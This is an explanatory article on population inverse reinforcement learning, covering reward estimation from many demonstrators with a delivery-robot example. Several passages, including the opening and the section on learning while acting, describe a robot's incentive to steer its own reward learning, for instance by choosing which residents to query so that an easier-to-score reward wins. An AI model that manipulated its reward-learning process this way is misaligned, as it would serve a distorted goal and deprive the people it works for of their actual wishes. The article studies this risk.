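# Population inverse reinforcement learning and the robot's incentive to distort what it learns from many people

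## What it means to learn a reward from many people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. An IRL algorithm takes a record of behaviour and infers a reward function, a rule that gives each action or outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. It reverses the usual task of reinforcement learning, in which an engineer supplies the reward function and a machine searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Population IRL extends the problem to many people whose reward functions differ but are related. A robot that serves all of them often has to act on a single reward function for the whole group, called the common reward. If the robot acts while it learns, its actions can change the behaviour it learns from, and it may score higher under some conclusions about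 the common reward than under others.

Researchers have mostly studied two problems separately: how to estimate rewards from many demonstrators (the people whose behaviour the robot learns from), and when a learner can manipulate the process that gives it its reward. No single paper seems to treat both under the name of population IRL, so an account of the subject has to combine the two lines of research.

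Learning a reward is useful because people find it hard to write one down. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction in The Gradient, uses the example of driving. An engineer would have to list every behaviour that matters, then decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Recorded driving already contains those trade-offs. The method also works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. They know of no larger published application.

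### Working backwards from behaviour

IRL models the situation in which a person acts as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and the return is the discounted sum of rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning finds a policy from a known reward, whereas IRL infers an unknown reward from demonstrations, which are sequences of states a person visited and actions they took.

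Most methods simplify the problem by describing each step with a few features, such as how many minutes a parcel took or how much noise the robot made in the corridor. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features, R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …, and the task is to find the weights θ. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that a policy's expected return equals the weighted sum of its feature counts, where a feature count is the average discounted total of a feature under the policy. A robot whose feature counts match the person's therefore earns the same return as the person under the person's true weights, even if those weights are unknown. This guarantee holds only if the features capture everything the person cares about, and only in the setting of the demonstrations, so a robot moved to a new building needs the weights themselves.

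People do not always take the best action, so the algorithm also needs a model of how they depart from it. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. Write Q(a) for the return that the person can expect after taking action a. The probability of the action is then

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/σ),

where the sum runs over all available actions b and σ sets the amount of noise. As σ falls towards zero the person almost always takes the best action, and with a very large σ they choose nearly at random. Between any two actions only the difference in Q counts. At σ = 1, an advantage of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better action, and an advantage of 2 gives about 7.4 to 1.

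The economists McFadden, in the 1970s, and Rust, in the 1980s, reached the same formula by studying discrete choices. In their version the person makes no mistakes. Each action carries a small extra payoff that the person can see and the observer cannot, and if these hidden payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution, the observer sees choices that follow the formula above. Machine learning treats the randomness as error and derives it by adding a bonus for varied behaviour to the person's objective. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone would value such variety for its own sake. If a resident who usually asks for fast delivery asks for a quiet one some night, they may have pressed the wrong button or had a baby asleep, and choice data alone cannot show which.

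### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose this resident picks fast delivery 73 times in 100 and quiet delivery 27 times. There are no later steps, so Q is the reward. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so under the model with σ = 1, fast delivery is worth about 1 more than quiet delivery. The choices determine only this difference, so rewards of 1 for fast and 0 for quiet fit them as well as 101 and 100, or −4 and −5. We also can't observe σ. Rewards of 10 and 0 with σ = 10 predict the same 73% as rewards of 1 and 0 with σ = 1, so we can't tell a strong preference acted on carelessly from a mild one acted on carefully.

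The ambiguity is worse without noise in the model. If the algorithm assumes that people are perfectly rational, a resident who always picks fast delivery fits every reward function that ranks fast above quiet, whatever the margin. The resident also fits a reward of zero for everything, because every choice is then optimal. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) uses the zero reward to show why the problem is ill-posed. With moderate noise in the model, a zero reward would mean an even split between the two buttons, so a 73–27 split is evidence against it.

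*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) supports this with a simulation. A simulated person moved through a grid to teach a robot where the rewards were, and the researchers varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be. The robot did best at an intermediate setting. It learned nothing when it assumed the person acted randomly. When it assumed perfect rationality, too many reward functions led to the same path, so the person couldn't signal which one was right.

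Some of the leftover ambiguity is harmless. Adding 100 to the reward for both options never changes which one is better, and neither does multiplying all rewards by ten if the robot serves only one person. Gleave and Toyer point to a more serious kind, where different reward functions fit everything the person did but lead to different actions in states that the demonstrations never reached. For example, a resident who has never had a delivery at three in the morning has given the robot no evidence of what they would want then. Scale also matters when the robot serves a group, because a robot that adds up rewards across residents will give more weight to whoever has the larger numbers.

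Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so IRL algorithms need a way to handle the ambiguity. Maximum causal entropy IRL, the most popular family when Gleave and Toyer wrote, matches the demonstrator's feature counts and otherwise assumes as little as possible, which yields one reward function. Bayesian IRL starts from prior probabilities over reward functions and updates them on the demonstrations, so every reward function compatible with the behaviour keeps some probability. It takes much more computation, and as of 2022 researchers had shown it working only in fairly simple environments. It is still more convenient for studying whether a robot can influence what it learns, because influence then means that the robot's actions shift the probabilities.

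### Where the name comes from

The phrase "population IRL" goes back to HumanCompatibleAI's *population-irl* (2018), a code repository that the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in February of that year. The repository, last changed in June 2019, is labelled "experimental" and describes its subject as agents with "different (but correlated) rewards". It holds the code for the paper by Gleave and Habryka, who wrote of "multi-task" IRL. For them a task could be grasping one type of container rather than another, but they noted that the same problem arises when different individuals do nominally the same thing, each with their own preferences and style. Their method estimates each reward while pulling it towards the group's average.

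The term has not become standard since, and similar terms refer to different problems. Tanskanen, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Policies Enable Efficient and Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Populations*, recover a separate reward for each player of a video game rather than a common one, and save computing time by solving the game once for a whole family of reward functions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) work on mean field games, which are models of very large numbers of interacting agents. Earlier methods in that field treated the population as one decision-maker with an average reward, which Chen and colleagues show is valid only when the agents cooperate fully. Neither project involves a robot that acts among the people it learns from.

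### Learning first, or learning while acting

A robot can learn from people before it acts. Somebody collects demonstrations, an algorithm fits a reward function to them, and the robot then maximises that function. The estimate may be poor, but the robot's actions can't influence it because the demonstrations have already been collected.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses a robot that learns and acts at the same time. The paper writes everything that happens to the robot as a history, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ, in which each a is an action of the robot and each o is what it observes next. A learning process is a rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions. Because the robot chooses its actions, its policy affects which histories occur and therefore which reward functions end up looking likely. When the robot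 learns from a recording made in advance, the evidence contains none of its actions, so it cannot influence what it learns in this way.

A robot can affect the evidence it learns from without doing harm. It does so whenever it asks a question, and it would learn slowly if it never asked. The problem arises when the robot's score also depends on which reward function it ends up learning. Human feedback then becomes, as Armstrong and colleagues put it, an optimisation target. If the robot can do well on one reward function but only poorly on another, it gains when the feedback favours the easier one.

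In practice, the two arrangements are not always easy to separate. A learning phase protects the evidence from distortion only if the robot stays passive, or at least chooses its actions without regard to the reward it will receive later. An operator who fits a reward to old records, deploys the robot, and then refits the reward to the behaviour of people who have lived with the robot for a year is slowly learning while the robot acts.

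Much of the work on learning while acting uses a model called the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the human's reward as their payoff. Only the human knows the reward function, though both know how likely each candidate was at the start. The robot's fixed aim is to get the human what the human wants, and it does this better the more it learns about the reward. It does not adopt the human's desires, so seeing someone reach for coffee should not make it want coffee for itself. The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without either being instructed to. Because that payoff is the human's actual reward, not the robot's estimate of it, the robot gains nothing from a wrong estimate as long as its model of the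 human is right.

### Demonstrators have strategies too

People can also shape the evidence the robot learns from, sometimes to help it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person puts a weight of 0.49 on each paperclip and 0.51 on each staple. Without the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that expects people to do what is immediately best for themselves would take this as a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot concludes that they are indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, even though two staples would be worth more on their own. In the equilibrium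 of this game, anyone whose weight on paperclips is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, does so.

This is benign because the two players share a payoff. It may not be benign in a group of people with different wishes. A resident who mildly prefers fast delivery might act as though quiet delivery were intolerable, to outweigh the neighbours. That resident would be a strategic demonstrator, someone who misrepresents their wishes to move the robot's behaviour their way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of several humans with competing objectives to future work, and compared it to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do well by telling the truth.

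The robot and the demonstrators can both influence what is learned, and the two influences need separate treatment because removing one leaves the other in place. A resident's exaggeration will still affect a learning process that the robot cannot steer, and the robot can still distort the result by choosing which residents to ask, even if they are all honest.

### A delivery robot and ten residents

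In a small example that isolates the robot's side of the problem, a delivery robot serves a building with ten residents, three on floor A and seven on floor B. It can deliver either fast or quietly, but must do the same for everyone. The common reward is whatever the majority of the ten wants. Two worlds are possible, each with probability 1/2.

| World | Floor A (3 residents) | Floor B (7 residents) | Common reward |
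|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | fast | fast | fast, 10 to 0 |
| Split | fast | quiet | quiet, 7 to 3 |

If fast is the common reward, the robot gets 10 for fast delivery. If quiet is the common reward, it gets 1 for quiet delivery. It gets 0 for the wrong choice in either case. These unequal rewards follow an example from Armstrong and colleagues, in which a child asks one parent for career advice and the reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. In both examples, the gap means that one goal is easier to score on than the other, so it doesn't imply that the residents who want speed care ten times as much.

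Before choosing how to deliver, the robot may question the residents of only one floor, who answer truthfully. It knows the table but not which world it is in. The set-up doesn't specify the learning process, which is the rule the robot uses to turn one floor's answers into probabilities that the common reward is fast or quiet. That rule determines whether the robot can gain by its choice of floor, and who loses if it does.

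## Estimating a shared reward from many demonstrators

A robot that learns from ten residents needs a rule for turning ten records of behaviour into reward functions. The simplest rule is to pool the records and treat them as one person's behaviour. Pooling makes the most of scarce data, and it is the right choice if everyone wants the same thing. If they don't, the inferred reward may fit nobody. For example, if five residents always ask for fast delivery and five always ask for quiet delivery, the pooled record shows an even split, which means indifference under the noisily rational model even though none of the residents is indifferent.

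The opposite rule is to fit each resident alone. One person's wishes then can't affect another's estimate, but the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the number of people, and each record covers only the situations its owner has met. A resident who is never at home on weekdays has shown nothing about weekday deliveries, even if nine neighbours have shown plenty. Faster computation doesn't solve this, since even the faster method of Tanskanen and colleagues needs each player's own demonstrations.

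Most methods fall between these extremes and make different assumptions about how people are alike. Partial pooling assumes that most people's reward functions are close to an average, so it pulls each person's estimate towards that average. Clustering assumes that people come in a few types and fits one reward function to each type. Other methods split each person's reward function into a goal that everybody shares and an individual style.

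### Maximum causal entropy IRL

Several of these methods build on maximum causal entropy IRL. With one person, many policies usually match that person's feature counts, and the method chooses the most random of them. Suppose a resident picks quiet delivery 27 times in 100, and there are two quiet routes that no feature distinguishes. Matching the counts fixes the share of quiet deliveries at 27%, but not how to divide them between the routes. Maximum causal entropy IRL gives each route 13.5%, because any other split would assume something that the demonstrations don't support.

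Write F(π) for the feature counts of a policy π and F(D) for the average feature counts in the demonstrations D. The causal entropy H(π) is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s) over all steps, which is larger the less predictable the actions are. The problem is then to

maximise H(π) subject to F(π) = F(D).

Gleave and Toyer solve it with a Lagrangian, the standard device for optimising under a constraint. They give each feature a multiplier, collect the multipliers in a vector θ, and form

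Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ·(F(π) − F(D)).

For a fixed θ the term with F(D) is a constant, so the best policy maximises H(π) + θ·F(π). But θ·F(π) is exactly the expected return under a reward function with weights θ. The multipliers came in only to enforce the constraint, and they turn out to be the reward weights. The best policy for given weights is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), with

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a) and

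Q(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where the sum runs over actions, φ(s,a) lists the features of a step, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. This is the noisily rational model with σ = 1, with a Q that allows for the person being noisy at later steps too. An algorithm computes V and Q from the last step backwards.

The algorithm finds the weights θ by minimising the maximised Λ. The slope of Λ with respect to θ is F(π) − F(D), so the algorithm repeatedly moves θ a small step in the opposite direction, F(D) − F(π). This raises the weight of any feature that the person shows more of than the current policy does. For example, suppose the resident again picks fast delivery 73 times in 100, but with only one quiet option. At a weight of 0 on speed, the policy picks each option half the time, so its count is 0.50 against the resident's 0.73, and the algorithm raises the weight. The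 weight settles at about 1, where the policy also picks fast delivery 73% of the time.

Gleave and Toyer show that, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the same steps also increase the likelihood of the demonstrations. The most random policy that matches the feature counts is therefore the maximum-likelihood fit of the noisily rational model. With the likelihood version, engineers can replace the weighted sum with a neural network. This seems to work well in practice, although the feature-matching argument no longer supports it.

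"Causal" means that each action may depend only on what has already happened. An earlier version of the method, from 2008, gave each whole trajectory a probability that rises with its return, which is harmless when actions have certain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer show the problem with uncertain outcomes, using an agent that can take a long, safe path or a shortcut that sometimes ends badly. If the return from a lucky shortcut is high enough, the older formula can make that trajectory very probable, as though the agent could choose how the shortcut turns out, and the learned policy then takes too many risks. The causal version is still used, for example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies it to crowds of interacting agents. Because the weights follow the counts, a person who knows the rule can raise a weight by overdoing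 the behaviour, a problem covered in the section on honest demonstrators.

### Pulling each person towards the group

In 2018 Gleave and Habryka extended this algorithm to several reward functions by adding one term. They assumed that most people's weights lie near the group mean θ̄, and penalised the squared distance from it. Their printed formulas disagree with each other. The objective adds the penalty to a log-likelihood, so that maximising it would push people apart, while the gradient subtracts it. The objective also sums over demonstrations where the gradient averages. A consistent version, for person i with demonstrations τᵢ₁, τᵢ₂, … up to number Nᵢ, is to maximise

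Jᵢ(θᵢ) = (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ log P(τᵢⱼ | θᵢ) − (λ/2)‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²,

which for a fixed θ̄ has the gradient

F(τᵢ) − F(πᵢ) − λ(θᵢ − θ̄).

Here F(τᵢ) is the person's average feature counts, πᵢ is the policy for weights θᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm repeatedly updates θ̄ to the mean of the current estimates. With λ = 0, it fits each person separately. As λ grows, everyone's weights converge on a single vector. This amounts to pooling, except that each person counts equally regardless of how many demonstrations they gave.

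At the solution the gradient is zero, so F(τᵢ) − F(πᵢ) = λ(θᵢ − θ̄). The policy no longer matches the person's feature counts exactly, and the gap is proportional to the difference between the person's weights and the mean. These differences sum to zero over the group, so the group's average counts still match. The penalty therefore worsens the match most for people whose weights are far from the mean, while the match stays exact for someone whose weights equal the mean.

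A single weight is enough to see how strong the pull is. Suppose the residents' weights on quiet delivery have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and one resident's own demonstrations suggest a weight of 5. If that estimate has variance s² and all the distributions are Gaussian, the best combined estimate is

(2/1 + 5/s²) / (1/1 + 1/s²).

With few demonstrations, the variance of the resident's own estimate is s² = 4, so that estimate counts for a fifth and the result is 2.6. With s² = 0.25 it counts for four fifths and the result is 4.4. The variance is usually inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so getting from 2.6 to 4.4 takes about sixteen times as many. Partial pooling relies on the neighbours mainly when a resident has given few demonstrations. This is sensible on average, but a resident whose true weight is 5 has to demonstrate a lot before the robot's estimate comes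 close.

The robot's estimate for the resident also depends on what it learns from the neighbours. If it had watched other people and arrived at a group mean of 3, its estimate for the resident would be 3.4 with s² = 4 and 4.6 with s² = 0.25, even though the resident did nothing different. A robot that chooses whom to watch can therefore shift its estimates of people it has barely watched.

With a fixed λ, the pull fades with more data only if the objective sums over demonstrations. The form above averages over them, so the pull is as strong after a thousand demonstrations as after one, and λ would have to shrink in proportion to 1/Nᵢ to reproduce the example.

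### The gridworld experiment

Gleave and Habryka tested the penalty on a nine-by-nine grid of walls and cells of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. The three reward functions assigned the same rewards to dirt, grass and lava but differed on the metals. Reward A rewarded only silver, reward B only gold, and A+B both. The algorithm had no information about what the cells contained and had to learn a separate reward for each, so it couldn't infer from one lava cell that the others were bad too.

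The researchers used each reward function in turn as the target. They gave the algorithm 1,000 simulated trajectories for each of the other two and between 1 and 100 for the target, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. With the penalty, the algorithm reached near-optimal behaviour in all five runs after two target trajectories, and in the best run after one. Fitting the target alone required at least 50 target trajectories even in the best run, and several runs still earned a negative total reward after 100.

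Pooling did well on A+B because someone who likes both metals is nearly as happy with a policy made for A or for B. It never reached a positive reward on A or B alone, even in its best run, which is unsurprising because at most 100 of the 2,100 pooled trajectories came from the target. Every method failed on A and B without target trajectories, so the penalised version must have learned a good deal from the one or two it was given.

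Gleave and Habryka also tried three penalty strengths, λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The middle value gave the highest average and the least variation between runs. The weak penalty gave erratic results when there were few target trajectories, as one would expect. The strong penalty also gave erratic results, and they suspect it made the estimate too sensitive to the particular trajectories drawn for the other two rewards. All three settings came close to the optimum after about 20 target trajectories, so sharing helped even with a badly chosen λ.

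These figures are easy to overinterpret. According to the abstract, the method succeeds with one demonstration where others need hundreds, but the results support a comparison of two demonstrations with fifty or more. The main comparison also uses λ = 0.1, the best value from a sweep on the same grid. The simulated demonstrators followed the algorithm's model of behaviour exactly, and data were abundant for two of the three reward functions. Learning from ten residents with five demonstrations each would be harder, because the group mean would also be uncertain.

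Results in continuous control were poor. The penalised algorithm needs to know how the environment works, and in larger problems it also needs hand-designed features. To avoid both requirements, Gleave and Habryka turned to adversarial IRL, which trains a neural-network reward function to distinguish the person's behaviour from a policy's, while the policy learns to imitate the person. Penalising the distance between network parameters makes little sense, because the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to how much the reward changes. They instead used meta-learning to search for starting parameters from which a few steps of training would fit any of the tasks.

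Gleave and Habryka tested the method on a car in a valley between two hills, with a flag on each. The right flag gave a reward of 100 and the wrong one a reward of -100. When the right flag was always on the same side, ordinary adversarial IRL was already near-optimal, so sharing didn't help. When the side changed at random between episodes, ordinary adversarial IRL couldn't reliably find a good policy even after 100 trajectories, and the shared version also failed. They concluded that the algorithm works only when there is one best way to behave. They also found that new policies trained on the learned rewards mostly failed, which is a problem for anyone who wants the reward function itself and not just an imitation.

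### Learning how much people differ

Choosing λ amounts to guessing how much people differ. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, had already proposed learning this from the data with a hierarchical model. Each person's reward function comes from an unknown population distribution, which has its own prior, and the demonstrations update both levels. The more alike the residents behave, the narrower the population distribution becomes and the more strongly it pulls on each resident's estimate. In the example above with s² = 4, raising the group variance from 1 to 4 moves the resident's estimate from 2.6 to 3.5.

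Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf gave two versions. One puts priors on the reward function and on the noise in people's choices, as in the noisily rational model. The other infers from the demonstrations which policy a person probably follows and adds a prior on how close to optimal people tend to be, so it doesn't need a formula for the noise. A reward function then becomes more probable if the inferred policy is close to optimal under it.

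In simulations with twenty tasks, they compared the first version with a flat model, which assumes one reward function behind all the demonstrations. The flat model still found policies that beat the demonstrators' own, but the hierarchical model did better. Its lead grew with the number of demonstrations, while the flat model slowly got worse because more data couldn't correct its assumption of a single reward function. Gleave and Habryka describe the hierarchical model's inference as intractable even for moderately sized problems. Their penalty is a substitute that takes less computation. It estimates the group mean but requires the user to set the spread around it.

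Pulling each person's estimate towards the mean also suits some populations better than others. If half the residents give quiet a weight of 0 and half give it a weight of 4, the method pulls every estimate towards the mean of 2, which is nobody's actual weight.

### Sorting people into types

Clustering is designed for populations like this. Babes-Vroman and colleagues' 2011 method starts with a guess at each type's reward function and computes the probability that each type produced each trajectory. It then refits the reward functions using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. The user must specify the number of types in advance. Choi and Kim removed that requirement in 2012 by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of clusters. A new trajectory's prior probability of joining an existing cluster is proportional to the cluster's size, and its prior probability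 of starting a new one is proportional to a constant α. The observed behaviour then updates these probabilities. For example, with α = 1 and nine trajectories in clusters of six and three, the tenth has a prior probability of 0.6 of joining the larger cluster, 0.3 of joining the smaller and 0.1 of starting its own.

Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, combined this idea with maximum entropy IRL and added a term that favours few clusters. They had seen workers on a farm's processing line sort onions in two ways, either inspecting them one at a time or rolling them over to judge many at once. In simulation, one robot arm demonstrated both techniques, and the researchers compared what three algorithms learned. Precision below is the share of binned onions that were blemished, and recall is the share of blemished onions that were binned.

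| Sorter | Inspecting: precision | Inspecting: recall | Rolling: precision | Rolling: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 100% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Arora and colleagues | 100% | 25% | 60% | 50% |
| Choi and Kim | 100% | 17% | 50% | 42% |
| Babes-Vroman and colleagues | 75% | 25% | 56% | 42% |

The ranking is based on few onions. Only twelve were blemished, so the difference between 25% and 17% recall is finding three onions instead of two. A separate measure, the value lost by acting on the learned reward, ranked the top methods in the same order and showed that the 2011 method converged on wrong reward functions. In a few runs, even the best method found only one cluster, which amounts to pooling. Its inspecting robot also sometimes picked up and put down the same onion repeatedly because one learned weight was too low.

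These methods cluster trajectories, so they can handle a person who switches between habits. But as Gleave and Habryka point out, they treat each cluster as a separate problem, so the estimate for a type with few members doesn't use data from the others, even where all types agree. Progress beyond small problems has also been slow. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) says the 2011 approach only works with discrete states and few features, and adapts it to continuous states for tutoring systems and health care.

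### A shared goal and personal styles

Types that agree about most things suggest a model with an explicit common part. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, write the reward behind strategy i as

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ,

where R₀ is the task reward that everyone shares, Sᵢ is the extra reward for a particular style and αᵢ is its weight. Taken alone, the equation doesn't say what belongs in which part, since anything could move from R₀ into every Sᵢ without changing the totals. The training therefore penalises large values of Sᵢ, which leaves in the style reward only what the shared reward can't explain. This resembles partial pooling, with R₀ in the place of the group mean. The penalty applies to the rewards that the networks produce, though, and so avoids the trouble with penalising network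 parameters.

The method assumes that all demonstrators prioritize the task over their own style. It also can't separate the task from a habit that everyone has. If all ten residents happen to leave their parcels by the door, R₀ will include a preference for leaving them there.

In simulation, splitting the reward into task and style parts worked well. For a pendulum balanced in twenty different ways, the learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for ordinary adversarial IRL. For a hopping robot with two gaits, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89. The learned style rewards were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.78 on the pendulum, compared with 0.64 when adversarial IRL learned each style separately.

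The researchers then asked ten students to guide a robot arm by hand through table-tennis strokes. Each student demonstrated a push, a slice and a topspin, forehand and backhand, and the researchers kept the recordings in which the arm returned the ball and the stroke looked as intended. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. The learned task reward averaged 1.48 for the successful returns and 1.28 for versions altered to look like misses.

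That result is encouraging for a physical robot, but it provides little evidence about differences between people. The researchers assigned the strokes and gave the algorithm the labels, so the "personal" part of the reward captured differences between strokes rather than between students. A robot in a building would have to work out which residents share a style without being given labels. There was also no true reward function to check the result against.

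### When people differ only in skill

Demonstrators can also behave differently because some are better at the task than others. They then share one reward function, but an estimate from their pooled demonstrations may reflect their mistakes as well as their preferences. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) assumes that all demonstrators mix the same optimal and suboptimal behaviour in different proportions, and aims to recover the optimal part without knowing who is skilled.

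Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, look for the reward function instead. Their algorithm is given a bound on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible return, and it keeps every reward function that satisfies all the bounds. A new demonstrator can shrink this set but not enlarge it. They prove that the set can converge on the correct reward function even if nobody performs well, provided the demonstrators cover enough different behaviour. They also construct cases where maximum entropy IRL stays wrong by a fixed amount, even with a separate noise level for each demonstrator, while their own method's error can be made arbitrarily small. One reason is that likelihood methods such as maximum entropy IRL tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often.

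The guarantee depends on valid bounds, because a bound that is too tight for even one demonstrator can rule out the true reward function. It also depends on people wanting the same thing. Suppose one resident always picks fast delivery, another always picks quiet, and the operator declares both to be perfect demonstrators. Only reward functions that value the two options equally will remain. The method then produces the same false indifference as pooling, even though it was designed to account for differences between demonstrators. An operator therefore has to decide whether people differ in skill or in wishes before choosing a method, and observing their behaviour may not be enough to settle this.

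### Sharing patterns instead of an average

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to people with different wishes and loosen the assumption about how they are related. They describe everyone's behaviour with the same few patterns, mixed differently for each person. For person i, the log-odds of action a against a reference action in state s are

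wᵢ₁φ₁(s,a) + wᵢ₂φ₂(s,a) + … + wᵢₖφₖ(s,a),

where the k patterns φ are common to all and the weights w are personal. The algorithm fits both to everybody's choices at once. It then converts each pattern into a reward function and mixes these with the same personal weights, so the expensive conversion happens k times and not once per person. This is called a low-rank model, because a table of log-odds with one row per person has rank at most k.

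For the resident who is never at home on weekdays, the robot can learn their mix of patterns from evenings and weekends, and learn from the neighbours what each pattern implies for weekdays. This works only if the neighbours who are at home on weekdays have sufficiently different mixes. If they all share one mix, the robot can't learn from their behaviour what each pattern would imply separately. Tran and colleagues tested this condition by deleting data from the agents who contributed most to one direction of variation. The error in that direction grew more than when they deleted the same amount of data without targeting those agents.

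The most important comparison for choosing a method is how well each one estimates rewards in states that an agent never visited itself. With 128 simulated agents and 500 decisions each, the correlation between estimated and true rewards in those states was as follows.

| Method | Driving | Navigation | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four clusters | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
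| Low-rank sharing | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Pooling did poorly on all three tasks. Fitting each agent alone nearly caught up on the driving task with 10,000 decisions per agent, but not on the other two. So for a robot that has seen little of each person, some form of partial sharing looks clearly better than pooling everyone or fitting each person alone, and continuous mixtures look better than a handful of types.

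How far this carries over to people is less clear. The simulated agents' rewards had four hidden preference dimensions, which suits a method that looks for a few shared patterns. The comparison didn't include a penalty on distance from the group mean, so it doesn't measure how much the patterns add to simple partial pooling. The mathematical guarantees cover an exact conversion from patterns to rewards, but the experiments used a faster approximation. Tran and colleagues leave tests on real behaviour to future work. Their method also returns a separate reward function for each agent, so a robot that must treat all ten residents alike still has no single function to maximise.

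## Deciding what to maximise when people disagree

If the ten residents' reward functions are imperfect copies of one original, the robot can try to estimate that original and treat the differences as error. If the residents want different things, there is no original to estimate, so somebody has to decide how to combine their wishes.

### Teachers who want roughly the same thing

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study the more favourable case. They assume that there is one true weight vector w*, and that teacher i acts on

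wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ,

where ηᵢ is random noise, independent across teachers. Each teacher behaves optimally for their own weights, and the robot sees one trajectory from each. It needs a policy that does well under w*, even though no teacher may hold exactly those weights. The paper defends the assumption with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Speakers of a language share a grammar but make slips when they are distracted or forget how a sentence began, and people may likewise share moral rules that they apply imperfectly.

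The guarantee has two parts. The first compares the robot with a "uniform mixture", a policy that picks one teacher at random and acts as that teacher would for a whole trajectory. A robot that matches the average feature counts of the demonstrations earns almost the same return as this mixture, for the same reason as with a single demonstrator. The remaining difference comes from sampling error and from cutting trajectories short. To keep the difference below ε with probability 1 − δ, the theorem asks for at least

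n = 72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

teachers, where d is the number of features. With two features, γ = 0.9 and 95% probability, a tolerance of 1 on returns that can reach about 14 takes some 53,000 teachers. That is a worst-case figure. In two simulated tasks, Noothigattu and colleagues found that 50 teachers were enough to make the two returns nearly identical.

The second part compares the mixture with the best policy π*. Under their own weights, teacher i does at least as well with their own policy πᵢ as with π*, so any loss under the true weights must come from the noise. It is at most

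ηᵢ·(F(πᵢ) − F(π*)).

Feature counts are bounded, so small noise can only cause a small loss. If the noise on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation ρ, the expected loss grows at most in proportion to dρ. Adding teachers doesn't reduce this loss, because averaging their policies doesn't remove the flaws in them. In a simulated sailing task with true weights between −1 and 1, the mixture's return fell from 14.27 at ρ = 0.5 to 9.84 at ρ = 1.

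Sometimes the robot can do better than its average teacher. An experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues can be restated with deliveries. Fast delivery scores 2 on speed and −δ on quiet, where δ is now a small positive number. Quiet delivery scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 1 on both. The true weights are 1 and 1, so the compromise is worth 2 and the others 2 − δ. But a teacher picks the compromise only if their two noisy weights are positive and within a factor of 1 + δ of each other. With 500 teachers and ρ = 1, the compromise was the least common choice whenever δ was below about 1, so copying the most popular choice failed. The researchers' algorithm looked for weights that would produce the observed shares of choices, and found the compromise every time at values of δ well below 1.

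It could do so because it knew the features and the shape of the noise, but even that isn't always enough. The researchers also construct a case with more features in which different true weights, with different best options, lead to exactly the same shares of choices. In that case, no amount of data can show which option is best, and no algorithm can guarantee a higher return than the uniform mixture.

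Several departures from the model weaken these results. As with one demonstrator, the features have to cover everything people care about. The bound on the loss fails if teachers don't act optimally on their own weights. For example, if every teacher overrates speed, the robot will too. Disagreement weakens the results most. Suppose half the residents put a weight of +1 on quiet and half put −1. The theorem still holds if we call the midpoint, 0, the true weight and treat everyone's actual wishes as noise, but it then allows a loss as large as anything the residents have at stake.

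### Averaging behaviour or averaging wishes

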